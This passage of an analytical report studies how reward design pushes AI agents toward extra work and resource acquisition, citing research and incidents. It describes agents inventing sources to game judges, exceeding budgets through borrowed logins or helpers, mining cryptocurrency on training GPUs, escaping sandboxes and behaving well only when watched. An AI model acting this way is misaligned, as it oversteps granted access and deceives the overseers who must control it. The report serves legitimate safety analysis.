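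### A pass mark with a small price

A pass mark goes further and removes the differences. The developer can replace the score with

min(score, 0.8),

so that partial work still earns partial credit, and anything above 0.8 earns the same. Adding a price of 0.001 per search breaks the tie between 16 searches and more, so the market report agent stops at 16.

The same rule works on the easier and harder tasks from the earlier table, where the agent stops after 5 and 53 searches. A single small price is enough because the pass mark sets the required quality, and the price only has to make unnecessary work slightly unattractive. The developer doesn't need to estimate each task's difficulty, but does need a score that means the same thing on every task. A rubric can come close to providing such a score, but an ordinary reward model can't.

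Uncertainty about the grade makes the agent do more than the pass mark requires. If the agent earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a report whose true score is just above the pass mark of 0.8 after 16 searches has only a 62% chance of passing. At a price of 0.001, the agent does best to continue to 27 searches. A more reliable grader would let it stop sooner at the same price and pass mark.

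A pass mark also doesn't correct any faults in how the grader judges work. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit recovered little of the lost appropriateness. A pass mark based on the same badly combined criteria would let the agent stop sooner, but with the same kind of answer.

### Does a limit on total reward prevent exploitation?

If an agent can earn only a fixed amount from a reward, cheating to get more should be pointless. Metoyer tested this idea in a small grid world in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026). The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The sooner it reached the goal, the more it earned, up to a maximum of 1.

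It also had three "needs": to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Metoyer defined the agent's discomfort as the sum of the squared needs, which was 0.75 at the start, and rewarded every decrease, with increases counting as negative rewards. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting discomfort minus the final discomfort, so the agent could never collect more than 0.75 from them.

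Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, none of the 20 runs with the action learned the task, while all 20 without it did.

The agents did not maximize their reward. Using the reset once or twice and then reaching the goal would have earned at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked. The trained agents earned about 0.7, nearly all of it from keeping their needs low, and their actions stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an agent acting at random already presses the reset often enough to collect most of the limited reward, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence on what it learns.

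A price on the reset action fixed the problem, provided it was high enough.

| Price for each reset | Training runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Before the experiment, Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a price of 0.1. In all, 9 of the study's 23 hypotheses were wrong, so the explanation is less certain than the result.

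The experiment used one learning algorithm in two simple environments and no language models, so it can't show how often a pass mark would fail in the same way. But it refutes the general claim that a bounded reward is safe from exploitation. A bound limits the reward from an exploit, but the policy may still use the exploit instead of doing the work. If the market report agent can get a score of 0.8 from the judge for a report with invented sources, a pass mark of 0.8 removes its reason to invent more, but it still has a reason to invent the first few.

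Metoyer could also penalize the exploit because it was a known action that the software could count. A developer who hasn't discovered how a policy exploits its judge can't penalize that exploit.

### The devices compared

In this table, the market report agent may make at most 50 searches unless the device sets a lower limit.

| Device | Where the agent stops | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
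|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.02 per search | 16 | Makes low-value searches not worth doing, whatever the budget | The right price differs by task; too high a price teaches the agent not to try; uncounted work stays free |
| Hard budget of 16 searches | 16 | Guarantees a limit on the searches it counts | More searches would still raise the score, so the agent uses any increase in the budget |
| 20 free searches, then 0.02 each | 20 | Protects necessary work from the penalty | The agent has a reason to use the whole allowance, and a moving limit can keep tightening |
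| Reward that levels off, no price | 50 | Reduces the gain from polishing good work or exploiting the grader further | The gain never reaches zero, and GRPO can magnify what remains |
| Pass mark of 0.8, with 0.001 per search | 16 | Ends the reward for better work, and suits tasks of different difficulty | Needs a score with a fixed meaning; an unreliable grader causes extra work; the agent can still cheat to reach 0.8 |

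## Does pressure to do more become pressure to acquire resources?

Pressure to do more could become pressure to acquire resources when an agent reaches a hard budget but more work would still raise its score. The agent would then gain from anything that extended the budget, such as asking the client for more searches, borrowing a colleague's login, or starting a second agent with its own allowance. Whether the agent tries to get more resources depends on how much the extra searches would raise its score, how hard they are to get, whether an easier trick would raise the score as much, and what motives training has given the agent.

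### Why almost any goal seems to need resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different purposes would pursue many of the same means. Computing and acting both take space, time, matter and energy, and he wrote that almost "any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses that line as its central example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which listed resource acquisition alongside self-preservation and the protection of one's own goals.

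According to Arbital, an agent would use every unit of energy it can get if, for any plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more unit. An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible meets this condition. So does an agent that only wants a single button to stay pressed, because it can raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 by building a fortress around the button and storing energy for repairs. Neither agent needs to want resources for their own sake, since they help it achieve its goal.

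Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the same reasoning to finite targets. An AI with the goal of making a million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. If it maximizes the probability of having reached the target, it has a reason to keep checking and to gather whatever helps it check. Asking for only a 95% probability doesn't solve the problem, because many plans would meet that standard and the goal gives the AI no reason to choose a modest one.

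The market report shows how large this incentive might be. Suppose the agent has to score 0.8 to pass, and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier example. Its chance of passing is 94% after 20 searches, 99.9% after 30 and 99.995% after 50. Any number of further searches would add less than 0.00002 to that chance, because the true score can't exceed 1 and the grader's errors would remain. If searching had no downside, the agent would still have a reason to continue, but a 1 in 50,000 risk of losing the whole score would outweigh the gain. Bostrom's argument establishes the direction of the incentive, but its size depends on the task.

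Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replied that people mostly want AI systems to perform tasks with limited scope, time and resources. Drexler argued against instrumental convergence using Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the claim is true, he reasoned, a very capable system can have the goal of finishing one job within a fixed budget, which gives it little reason to accumulate anything.

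The disagreement depends on whether the limit is part of the goal. If the task is to write the report in no more than ten searches, an eleventh search fails the task. But if the score depends only on the report, the limit is an obstacle, and a capable agent may look for a way around it. Arbital accepts a similar exception for an agent that has a penalty for its impact on the world and a goal it can satisfy with bounded effort. Such an agent would probably acquire only the minimum it needed, but its designers would have to build in both the penalty and the bounded goal.

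The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned how strong the convergence is. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) uses decision theory to work out which choices would be rational for an agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including resource acquisition, and concluded that the results give Bostrom's warning of catastrophe weak support at best. The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, because having more choices later is close to what extra resources provide. Developers also don't pick a trained agent's grader at random. They know the grader, the budget and the tools, and can ask whether more resources would help with the particular task.

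Other sceptics argue from how training works. A policy learns from what it did in its episodes, and it can add another section to a report in every episode. Gathering resources usually takes several steps that earn no reward by themselves, and it helps only if the agent then makes good use of what it gathered. On this view, training should produce simple habits like adding sections long before it produces accumulation. That seems right about the order, but accumulation could still come later. Arbital describes how this could happen without planning. If better results tend to follow extra computing power, training may reinforce whatever behaviour preceded the extra power.

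### The value of a larger budget

Let V(*B*) be the best expected score the agent can get in this episode with a budget of *B* searches. Suppose an attempt to get *D* more searches costs *c* points of score. With probability *q*, someone notices and cancels the run, which then scores zero. Otherwise the attempt succeeds. It is worth making if

(1 − *q*) × V(*B* + *D*) − *c* > V(*B*),

which is the same as

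V(*B* + *D*) − V(*B*) > *c* + *q* × V(*B* + *D*).

The left side is the extra score that the larger budget buys, and the right side is the cost and risk of getting it.

On the invented curve, where each search closes a tenth of the remaining gap, raising the cap from 10 searches to 20 increases the score from 0.651 to 0.878. If trying to get that increase has no other downside, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of cancellation is below 26%. Raising the cap from 50 to 60 adds only 0.0034, so trying is not worthwhile if the chance of cancellation is above 0.34%.

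A pass mark changes the gains in a less obvious way.

| Change in the cap | No pass mark | Partial credit up to 0.8 | 1 for reaching 0.8, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 searches | 0.227 | 0.149 | 1 |
| 50 to 60 searches | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The bounded task needs only 16 searches, so an agent with a cap of 50 has no reason to seek more. An agent with a cap of 10 can't finish, and has reason to seek at least six more searches whichever kind of pass mark the developer uses. The all-or-nothing version creates the strongest incentive in the table. An agent scores zero if it stays within the limit or is caught breaking it, so even a small chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile if the attempt itself doesn't lower its score. If getting caught scored −1, the attempt would be worthwhile only when the chance of detection was below 50%.

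A budget that is generous for one task can be too small for another. On the harder task from the previous section, where each search closes only 3% of the gap, the agent reaches a score of 0.782 after 50 searches, three searches short of the pass mark. The grader and the cap are the same ones that made the easier task safe.

So a budget that runs out while more work would still raise the reward matters at least as much as an open-ended grader. In the main example it matters more. Starting from a cap of 10 searches and no pass mark, adding partial credit up to 0.8 reduces the value of ten more searches from 0.227 to 0.149, while raising the cap to 50 reduces it to 0.003. The open-ended grader matters more when the score flattens slowly. On the harder task, going from 50 searches to 60 is still worth 0.057 without a pass mark, compared with 0.018 with partial credit up to 0.8. But an open-ended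 grader creates pressure to acquire resources only when the agent could use more than it has, and a bounded task with too small a budget creates the same pressure without an open-ended grader. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of the alignment issues behind several security incidents, so narrow objectives matter in practice too.

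How often agents reach their budget limits depends on the task. The Gemini agent from the previous section averaged about 14 searches when it was allowed 100, so a higher limit would not have helped it. But on the technical tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 79% of the unresolved runs hit the 90-minute limit. Many of those agents might have scored higher with more time or faster hardware.

Large budgets discourage acquisition in these examples because the downsides are fixed while the gains shrink. That protection disappears if effort is the only downside. Suppose asking for ten more searches uses up one of the searches the agent already has. Asking is then worthwhile if the request has more than a 15% chance of success, whether the cap is 10 or 50, because on this curve the lost search and the ten extra ones shrink in value at the same rate. A developer who relies on a generous budget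 therefore still needs a fixed penalty for unauthorized attempts, even if it is small.

Penalizing searches can backfire if the penalty doesn't apply to every source. At a penalty of 0.02 per search, the market report agent stops at 16 searches, and its reward is 0.815 − 0.32, or 0.495. A borrowed login that allowed 50 uncounted searches would raise this to 0.995. The penalty gave the agent a stopping point, but it also made uncounted access worth half the maximum score. With a pass mark of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.001 per search, the same login would save the agent only 0.016.

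### Cheaper ways to gain the same points

An agent that would benefit from more resources will seek them only if doing so works better than its other ways of raising its score. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 flight would get you to San Francisco, but a sensible traveller wouldn't buy it if someone else sold the same flight for $400.

The table compares these for the market report agent once it has reached a cap of 10 searches. The figures come from separate invented examples earlier in the report, so their relative sizes are only rough.

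| Route | Possible gain | What it requires | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text | 0.21 for restating 20 uncertain points | Only tokens | After a few repetitions, or at the length limit |
| Exploiting the judge | Up to all the missing points | An error that the judge makes reliably | When the grader checks the evidence |
| More permitted searches | 0.039 for the tenth | Nothing | At the cap |
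| Searches or compute beyond the cap | 0.23 for ten more searches | Permission, or a way round the limit | When the score flattens |

Restating every point raises the score almost as much as doubling the search budget, and the agent can do it immediately, without permission. If the judge also accepts invented market figures, the agent has even less use for a paid database.

Padding and invention are easier ways to raise a score than acquiring resources, so they come first. They also make acquisition less valuable, because extra research can no longer add the points they have already gained. If they closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score, the value of ten more searches would fall from 0.227 to 0.091.

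When a judge recognizes padding and checks sources, easy ways to score disappear and the value of ten more searches rises back to 0.227. Better grading is still worthwhile, since most of the pressure then leads to real research. But if the budget stays tight, some of it may lead the agent to get around the budget. A developer who improves the grader should check that the agent has enough resources to meet the new standard honestly.

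An agent runs out of easy ways to raise its score soonest when the score comes from a test that words can't influence, such as how fast a program runs or whether a model reaches a given accuracy. In such work, more computing time often directly improves the result. Pressure to acquire resources should be greatest on tasks that need a lot of compute and have reliable graders and small budgets, and weak on reports graded by a lenient judge, where the length problem is worst.

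Training also favours whatever the policy already does. Suppose a policy restates points in 20% of its attempts and tries to get a bigger budget in 0.1% of them. With eight attempts at each request, 83% of groups include at least one that restates points, but only 0.8% include one that tries to get a bigger budget. Group-relative training can reinforce only behaviour that it samples, so restatement has far more chances to be reinforced. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simulated policy to illustrate these "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's habits at the start of training influence its habits at the end.

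A rare behaviour can still be strongly reinforced when it appears. If seven of eight attempts tie and the eighth scores higher because it obtained more searches, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, however small the difference in score. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of attempts, it appears about once in 125 groups, which is dozens of times in a long training run. If it occurs in one attempt in a million, it appears about once in 125,000 groups and might never occur during training.

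### From pressure to motive

The argument so far assumes that the agent calculates its best option. A real policy may only have habits, which it can acquire without having a high score as a goal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to study how such habits spread. The equation's main term is the covariance between a trait and success, so a trait becomes more common if attempts that show it tend to score higher than attempts that don't. In the small simulation described earlier, traits associated with low reward became rarer.

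A habit of acquiring resources could spread in the same way. If the attempts in which the agent starts extra helpers are also the best planned, training will reinforce both the planning and the use of helpers, even if the helpers contribute nothing. If the helpers waste tokens or trigger a penalty, training will discourage their use. Such a habit could cause problems once the agent is deployed, but like the fixed habit of making 50 searches, it wouldn't adjust to what the job needed.

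By contrast, an agent that models its grader can work out new ways to score. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Besides the honesty test described earlier, they used 14 coding evaluations in which the invented documents described a grader whose preferences conflicted with those of users or developers on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Over the o3 training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

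Some of this was visible in the models' written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a version someone else had trained to cheat on its tests. The documents about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. Training that rewards exploiting one grader may therefore leave a model more willing to please graders in general.

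The effect didn't replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The o3 result may therefore depend on the model or on the amount and variety of its reinforcement learning.

Two theoretical studies link varied training to reward seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a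 simplified mathematical model, in which diverse enough training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be.

In office work, adding a demand scenario helps only with market reports, while finding out what the grader rewards and supplying it helps with every task. Getting more resources helps with many tasks, but only when the budget limits the work and the tools allow the model to get more. In most training environments, at least one of those conditions probably fails. If so, varied training would select for reward-seeking much more directly than for resource acquisition. Acquisition would then come mainly from a reward-seeking model that reaches a budget limit and recognizes that more resources would help.

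For such a model, the risk *q* in the earlier condition depends on what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues count deployment monitors as graders too. A reward-seeker will not use a borrowed login if it expects the monitor to notice, but it will see no risk if it thinks nobody is watching. Good behaviour in a closely watched test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also warn that, in the extreme, a reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process itself, which would be a direct form of acquiring access. Their experiments did not test this, and none of their headline results involves a choice about resources.

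Whether pressure to do more becomes pressure to acquire resources depends largely on which scores the model is trying to raise. If it is trying to raise only the current episode's score, resources are of no use to it after its work is graded. It might borrow a login to finish a report, but it has no reason to create an account for later. If it is also trying to raise the scores of future copies of itself, it has a reason to accumulate resources.

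Even with a generous budget, an agent can have good reason to acquire resources if it counts the scores of future reports. With a cap of 50 searches, an account that allows ten more adds 0.0034 to a report's score. If setting up the account carries a one-time penalty of 0.05, it isn't worthwhile for a single report, but an agent that counted the scores of all future reports would break even after 15.

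Training usually discourages this longer view when acting on it lowers the agent's score. An agent that gives up 0.05 of its score to help later episodes falls below its group's average, so training makes that behaviour less likely. But training doesn't discourage an agent from caring about later episodes if it has no opportunity to act on that concern, or if it deliberately waits until training is over. Højmark and colleagues make a related distinction between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their method can't tell the two apart, because both do what they think the grader rewards while they are being graded. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model grew more concerned with graders in at least one major training run, but it doesn't show whether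 that concern extends past the end of the episode.

### The strongest formal case

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect objective will do great harm. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the agent maximizes a proxy, such as a reward model fitted to people's choices. The proxy depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

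Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two agents that have no information about what the designer wants. One follows a random policy, like a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there. It is useless but harmless. The other is extremely capable and maximizes a random objective, so it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The danger in their model therefore comes from capability. They call a result catastrophic if its true value is below a threshold set between the values these two agents achieve.

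Their main theorem concerns how much the proxy has to reveal about the designer's true preferences. To keep the expected result at or above the threshold *v*, the proxy must contain at least

(1 / *p*) × [*v* log₂(*v* / *e*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*) / (1 − *e*))]

bits of information about them. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent aiming for one specific outcome could reach it, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. The number *e* is slightly above the average true value of what an agent with a random objective would produce. The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer, because it takes more information to pick one out. The division by *p* is there because the chosen outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the designer in effect has to supply a list of about 1 / *p* alternatives.

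Suppose *v* is 0.5, *e* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. The bracket comes to 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. Marklund and colleagues get far larger numbers for a coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Describing an outcome completely may well take terabytes, but identifying a safe one takes much less if safe outcomes are fairly common. If one in a hundred is safe, it takes under 7 bits. The theorem is sound, but whether it makes safe objectives impractical depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

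It also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance and can't correct it later, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores best. It assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one market report is acceptable gives no information about whether a nearly identical report is. And it assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what the environment makes possible.

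Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true value. The relevant chance is then the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. They argue that this may be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That is plausible for the long-term state of a company's software, but much less so for one report, where an agent can nearly always produce some adequate version. If that chance were close to 1, the minimum in the example would drop to 2.3 bits. The proxy might still be hard to specify, but the theorem would no longer show that it is.

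The theorem still applies to an objective with a pass mark. Marklund and colleagues allow ties, and their agent breaks them by the options' order in an arbitrary list, without favoring the option that does least. This is Bostrom's objection to the 95% target in mathematical form. However, the model covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a grader that penalizes using someone else's login regardless of how the report turns out.

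A third theorem gives some reassurance. It shows that, under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some limit on the agent's optimization together give a better result than a policy chosen with no information. Penalizing departures from the original model and ending training early, two remedies described earlier, both limit optimization in this way. Marklund and colleagues also note that companies usually deploy models with fixed weights, which no longer explicitly optimize any objective. They leave to future research whether such models still behave as if they did.

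Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem predicts bad outcomes but does not predict that the agent will acquire resources along the way. In the paper's example of a catastrophe, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that shut equipment down, which reduces outages, and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a disastrous blackout without the agent needing any more access than it already had.

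## Which tools turn extra effort into resource acquisition, and has it been seen?

If the grader keeps rewarding more work on a report, an agent that can only write will write more, but one with a company login might improve the report by opening databases that nobody meant it to use.

### From using to taking

An agent can get more resources than its task granted, either by asking for ten more searches or by using a colleague's password. A five-step scale separates these cases. In the examples, the market report agent has a budget of 10 searches and needs 16 to reach a score of 0.8.

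| Step | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Uses part of what the task granted | Makes 7 of its 10 searches |
| Exhaust | Uses all of it | Makes all 10 |
| Request | Asks someone for more | Asks the client for ten more searches |
| Expand | Enlarges its own grant where the rules permit | Raises its limit to 20 with a quota tool it may use |
| Take | Gains something that nobody granted | Searches through a colleague's login |

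The redundant searches described earlier only used up a budget that the agent already had. An agent acquires resources when a person grants its request for more, when it expands its own budget within limits someone set in advance, or when it takes something nobody has approved. Only the last of these steps is unauthorized. The scale doesn't measure harm, since an agent could waste thousands of dollars with a purchasing tool it is allowed to use, while using someone's login without permission might cost nothing.

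Permission to use a resource is limited by purpose as well as by amount. If the client provides a computer for the market report and the agent runs its own project on it, the agent is taking resources, even though it uses no other computer.

Permission for an action also might not cover everything the action returns. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an authorized request for a cloud computer, which can return a machine with narrow reading rights for the task or one with the broader powers of a company service. Checking the price and the purchase doesn't settle whether the agent may use those powers. Suppose the client lets the agent spend $50, and it buys a $40 database subscription whose login also opens the client's sales records. The purchase is an ordinary use of the money, but reading the sales records would be taking unless a rule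 allows it.

### The same grader with different tools

Suppose the grader adds a small reward for each additional demand scenario in the market report. The table shows the behavior this reward can lead to with each of six sets of tools.

| Tools | What the grader can bring out | What it can't bring out | Furthest likely step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | More scenarios, repetition, invented figures | New data or computing time | Request, if someone can reply before the task ends |
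| Search | Every permitted search | An eleventh search, if the software enforces the limit | Exhaust or request |
| Code execution | Larger models of demand, heavy use of the computer | Use of machines that the software truly closes off | Take, if the isolation has gaps |
| Starting other agents | Helpers that search in parallel | Searches beyond a limit that covers the whole team | Expand |
| Spending money | Paid data and rented computers | Purchases above the balance | Expand, or take if a purchase returns too much access |
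| Holding credentials | Use of whatever the account opens | Use of what the account's permissions block | Take |

An agent that can only write text responds to the pressure by producing too much and exploiting the grader, as happened in the medical experiments. It can write that it needs more data, but this has an effect only if a person or another program can act on the request.

A search tool that only returns information does little to help an agent acquire resources. The agent can find a page about a paid database, but it can't open an account there. If it can also submit text, it may be able to open one by filling in a form. Developers may not expect agents to write to websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites, after researchers found roughly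 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

When an agent can execute code, its list of tools no longer describes what it can do. It may be permitted to write a program that calculates a thousand demand scenarios, but a program can also do anything else that the computer's permissions and network settings allow. Whether the agent can take resources depends on how well the developer has isolated the machine.

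Helpers matter most when the budget applies to each agent separately. If each agent may make 10 searches and none repeats another's work, the expected score on the invented curve rises from 0.651 with one agent to 0.878 with two, 0.958 with three and 0.985 with four. Adding the first helper raises the score as much as giving the original agent ten more searches. Limiting the team's total searches removes this gain, though helpers might still divide the work better.

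With a payment tool, an agent can buy data, computing power or human help, any of which could raise its score. A spending limit restricts only purchases. A $50 limit would stop the agent from buying a $60 database, but not from signing up for ten free trials.

An agent can take resources most easily when it has credentials, because it may only have to put a different account name in an ordinary command. During training, a policy is unlikely to escape a well-isolated computer by chance, but it might occasionally pick the wrong account, and training can reinforce that choice if the attempt scores well.

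As before, the agent has a reason to get more resources with these tools mainly when its budget keeps it from raising its score.

### Mining cryptocurrency during training

Developers have seen an agent take resources during reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open model called ROME, says that a firewall flagged unusual traffic from the training servers. The developers matched the alert times to their training records and traced the traffic to the agent's tool calls. The agent had diverted GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer.

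Both acts count as taking, because nobody had granted the training setup's GPUs for mining and the connection went beyond the limits the developers had intended.

The link to the grader is much weaker. According to *Let It Flow*, the task prompts did not ask for these acts and the tasks did not require them. ROME's programming tasks came with unit tests, which check whether code works, and mining cryptocurrency doesn't help code pass them. Nobody has shown that an open-ended rubric, or any other feature of the reward, drove the behaviour.

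*Let It Flow* calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't identify a goal that the mining served. It also doesn't compare the scores of attempts with and without mining, which would help to show whether training reinforced it. The violations recurred intermittently across several runs, without a clear pattern in time. If mining had reliably raised the score, it should have become more common as training continued, so the irregular timing is weak evidence that it didn't.

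Other explanations are at least as plausible. The policy may have learned to mine from text or examples earlier in training, or mining may have happened to accompany actions that earned reward, as in the trait-hitchhiking simulation above. The case shows that an agent with code execution can take computing power without being asked, but it is not an example of an agent seeking computing power to improve its deliverable.

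### Access outside the test environment

Several reports describe models that got past the limits of a test or training environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that reached the internet and another company's systems during cybersecurity tests in July. Some agents kept working to meet a condition that they wrongly believed the grader checked. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, but it does not link them to a grader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot.

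The July tests had a definite end. An agent had to find a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves success, and most of the agents involved already had it. Their further work did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's grader didn't check the extra condition they were trying to meet. The agents' beliefs about the grader therefore mattered more than the grader did, and a reward with a stopping point won't stop an agent that thinks the grader requires something else.

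OpenAI describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol, also searching for a flag, registered accounts with outside services and reused a credential that another agent had left in public. The agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it, which the institute considers a possible cause. When a task doesn't state what an agent may use, it is hard to tell extra effort from taking resources without permission.

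Persistence is another factor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but a model trained to work for long periods often kept trying, including by looking for ways out of its isolated environment. The training that helps an agent finish a difficult report may therefore also make it less likely to accept a limit.

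### Does reinforcement learning raise these tendencies?

In 2025, He, Li and colleagues built a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue the intermediate goals that instrumental convergence predicts. Its 76 written scenarios fall into six groups: avoiding shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving people. No group directly covers gathering money or computing power, though hacking and self-copying come close.

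The model answers in text, and an AI judge decides whether the answer shows the behaviour being tested. In one scenario, the model helps organize a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its plans, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that replies with a secret plan may have a tendency to plan secretly, or it may just be answering the question.

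The wording of the prompt matters a lot. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ended each scenario with a short instruction either to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first or to be transparent and accept human control. An instruction-trained Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters showed the behaviour in 81.69% of scenarios with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second. A difference of a few points between two models on this benchmark could therefore easily come from how they respond to the wording of the prompts.

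Comparing finished models with and without reinforcement learning has another weakness, because the models usually differ in other ways. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead followed a single model, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, through its training. It belongs to the same open family in which the reward-seeking experiment described earlier failed to replicate. The model was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on answers that software could check.

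Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows how many scenarios scored at least 0.5 for some of these checkpoints.

| Point in training | Share of scenarios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
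| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline, but the decline is much better supported. The number of scenarios with the behaviour fell from 29 at the start of reinforcement learning to 9 at the end. In the earlier rise, 13 of the 21 points between the first checkpoint and the peak came before reinforcement learning began. The peak, at step 200, is only six scenarios above the level at step 275, and the two AI judges agreed on 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model.

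The final model also scored significantly lower than the model after imitation. The behaviour disappeared in thirteen scenarios and appeared in three others. A 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same interval, though Alparslan and colleagues tested it only at the start and end.

The study can't separate the effect of the grader type from the rest of the training, because the stages used different data and methods and always came in the same order. The rate did rise when the model learned from comparisons and fall when it learned from answers that were either right or wrong, as someone worried about open-ended graders might predict. Alparslan and colleagues claim only that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives little direct incentive to gather resources.

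The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer could also have affected the decline, because a reasoning model can use that many before it reaches a plan. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, some of their answers may have ended before they could show the behaviour.

Even if the decline is reliable, it only shows a change in what the model wrote. The model had no account, budget or helper, so it couldn't acquire anything. A model may never carry out a plan it describes to copy itself, and it may still use a spare login it finds after it has stopped writing such plans. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that training may have reduced the expression of this reasoning without removing whatever produces it.

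OpenAI's review of the July incident provides some contrary evidence from agents' actions. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed their environments for hidden files and settings, and OpenAI found that training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorized communication between agents also rose. These actions are better evidence than written plans that reinforcement learning can strengthen the search for access, but they come from one run, with no matching run under a different grader.

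### What agents do when the permitted route closes

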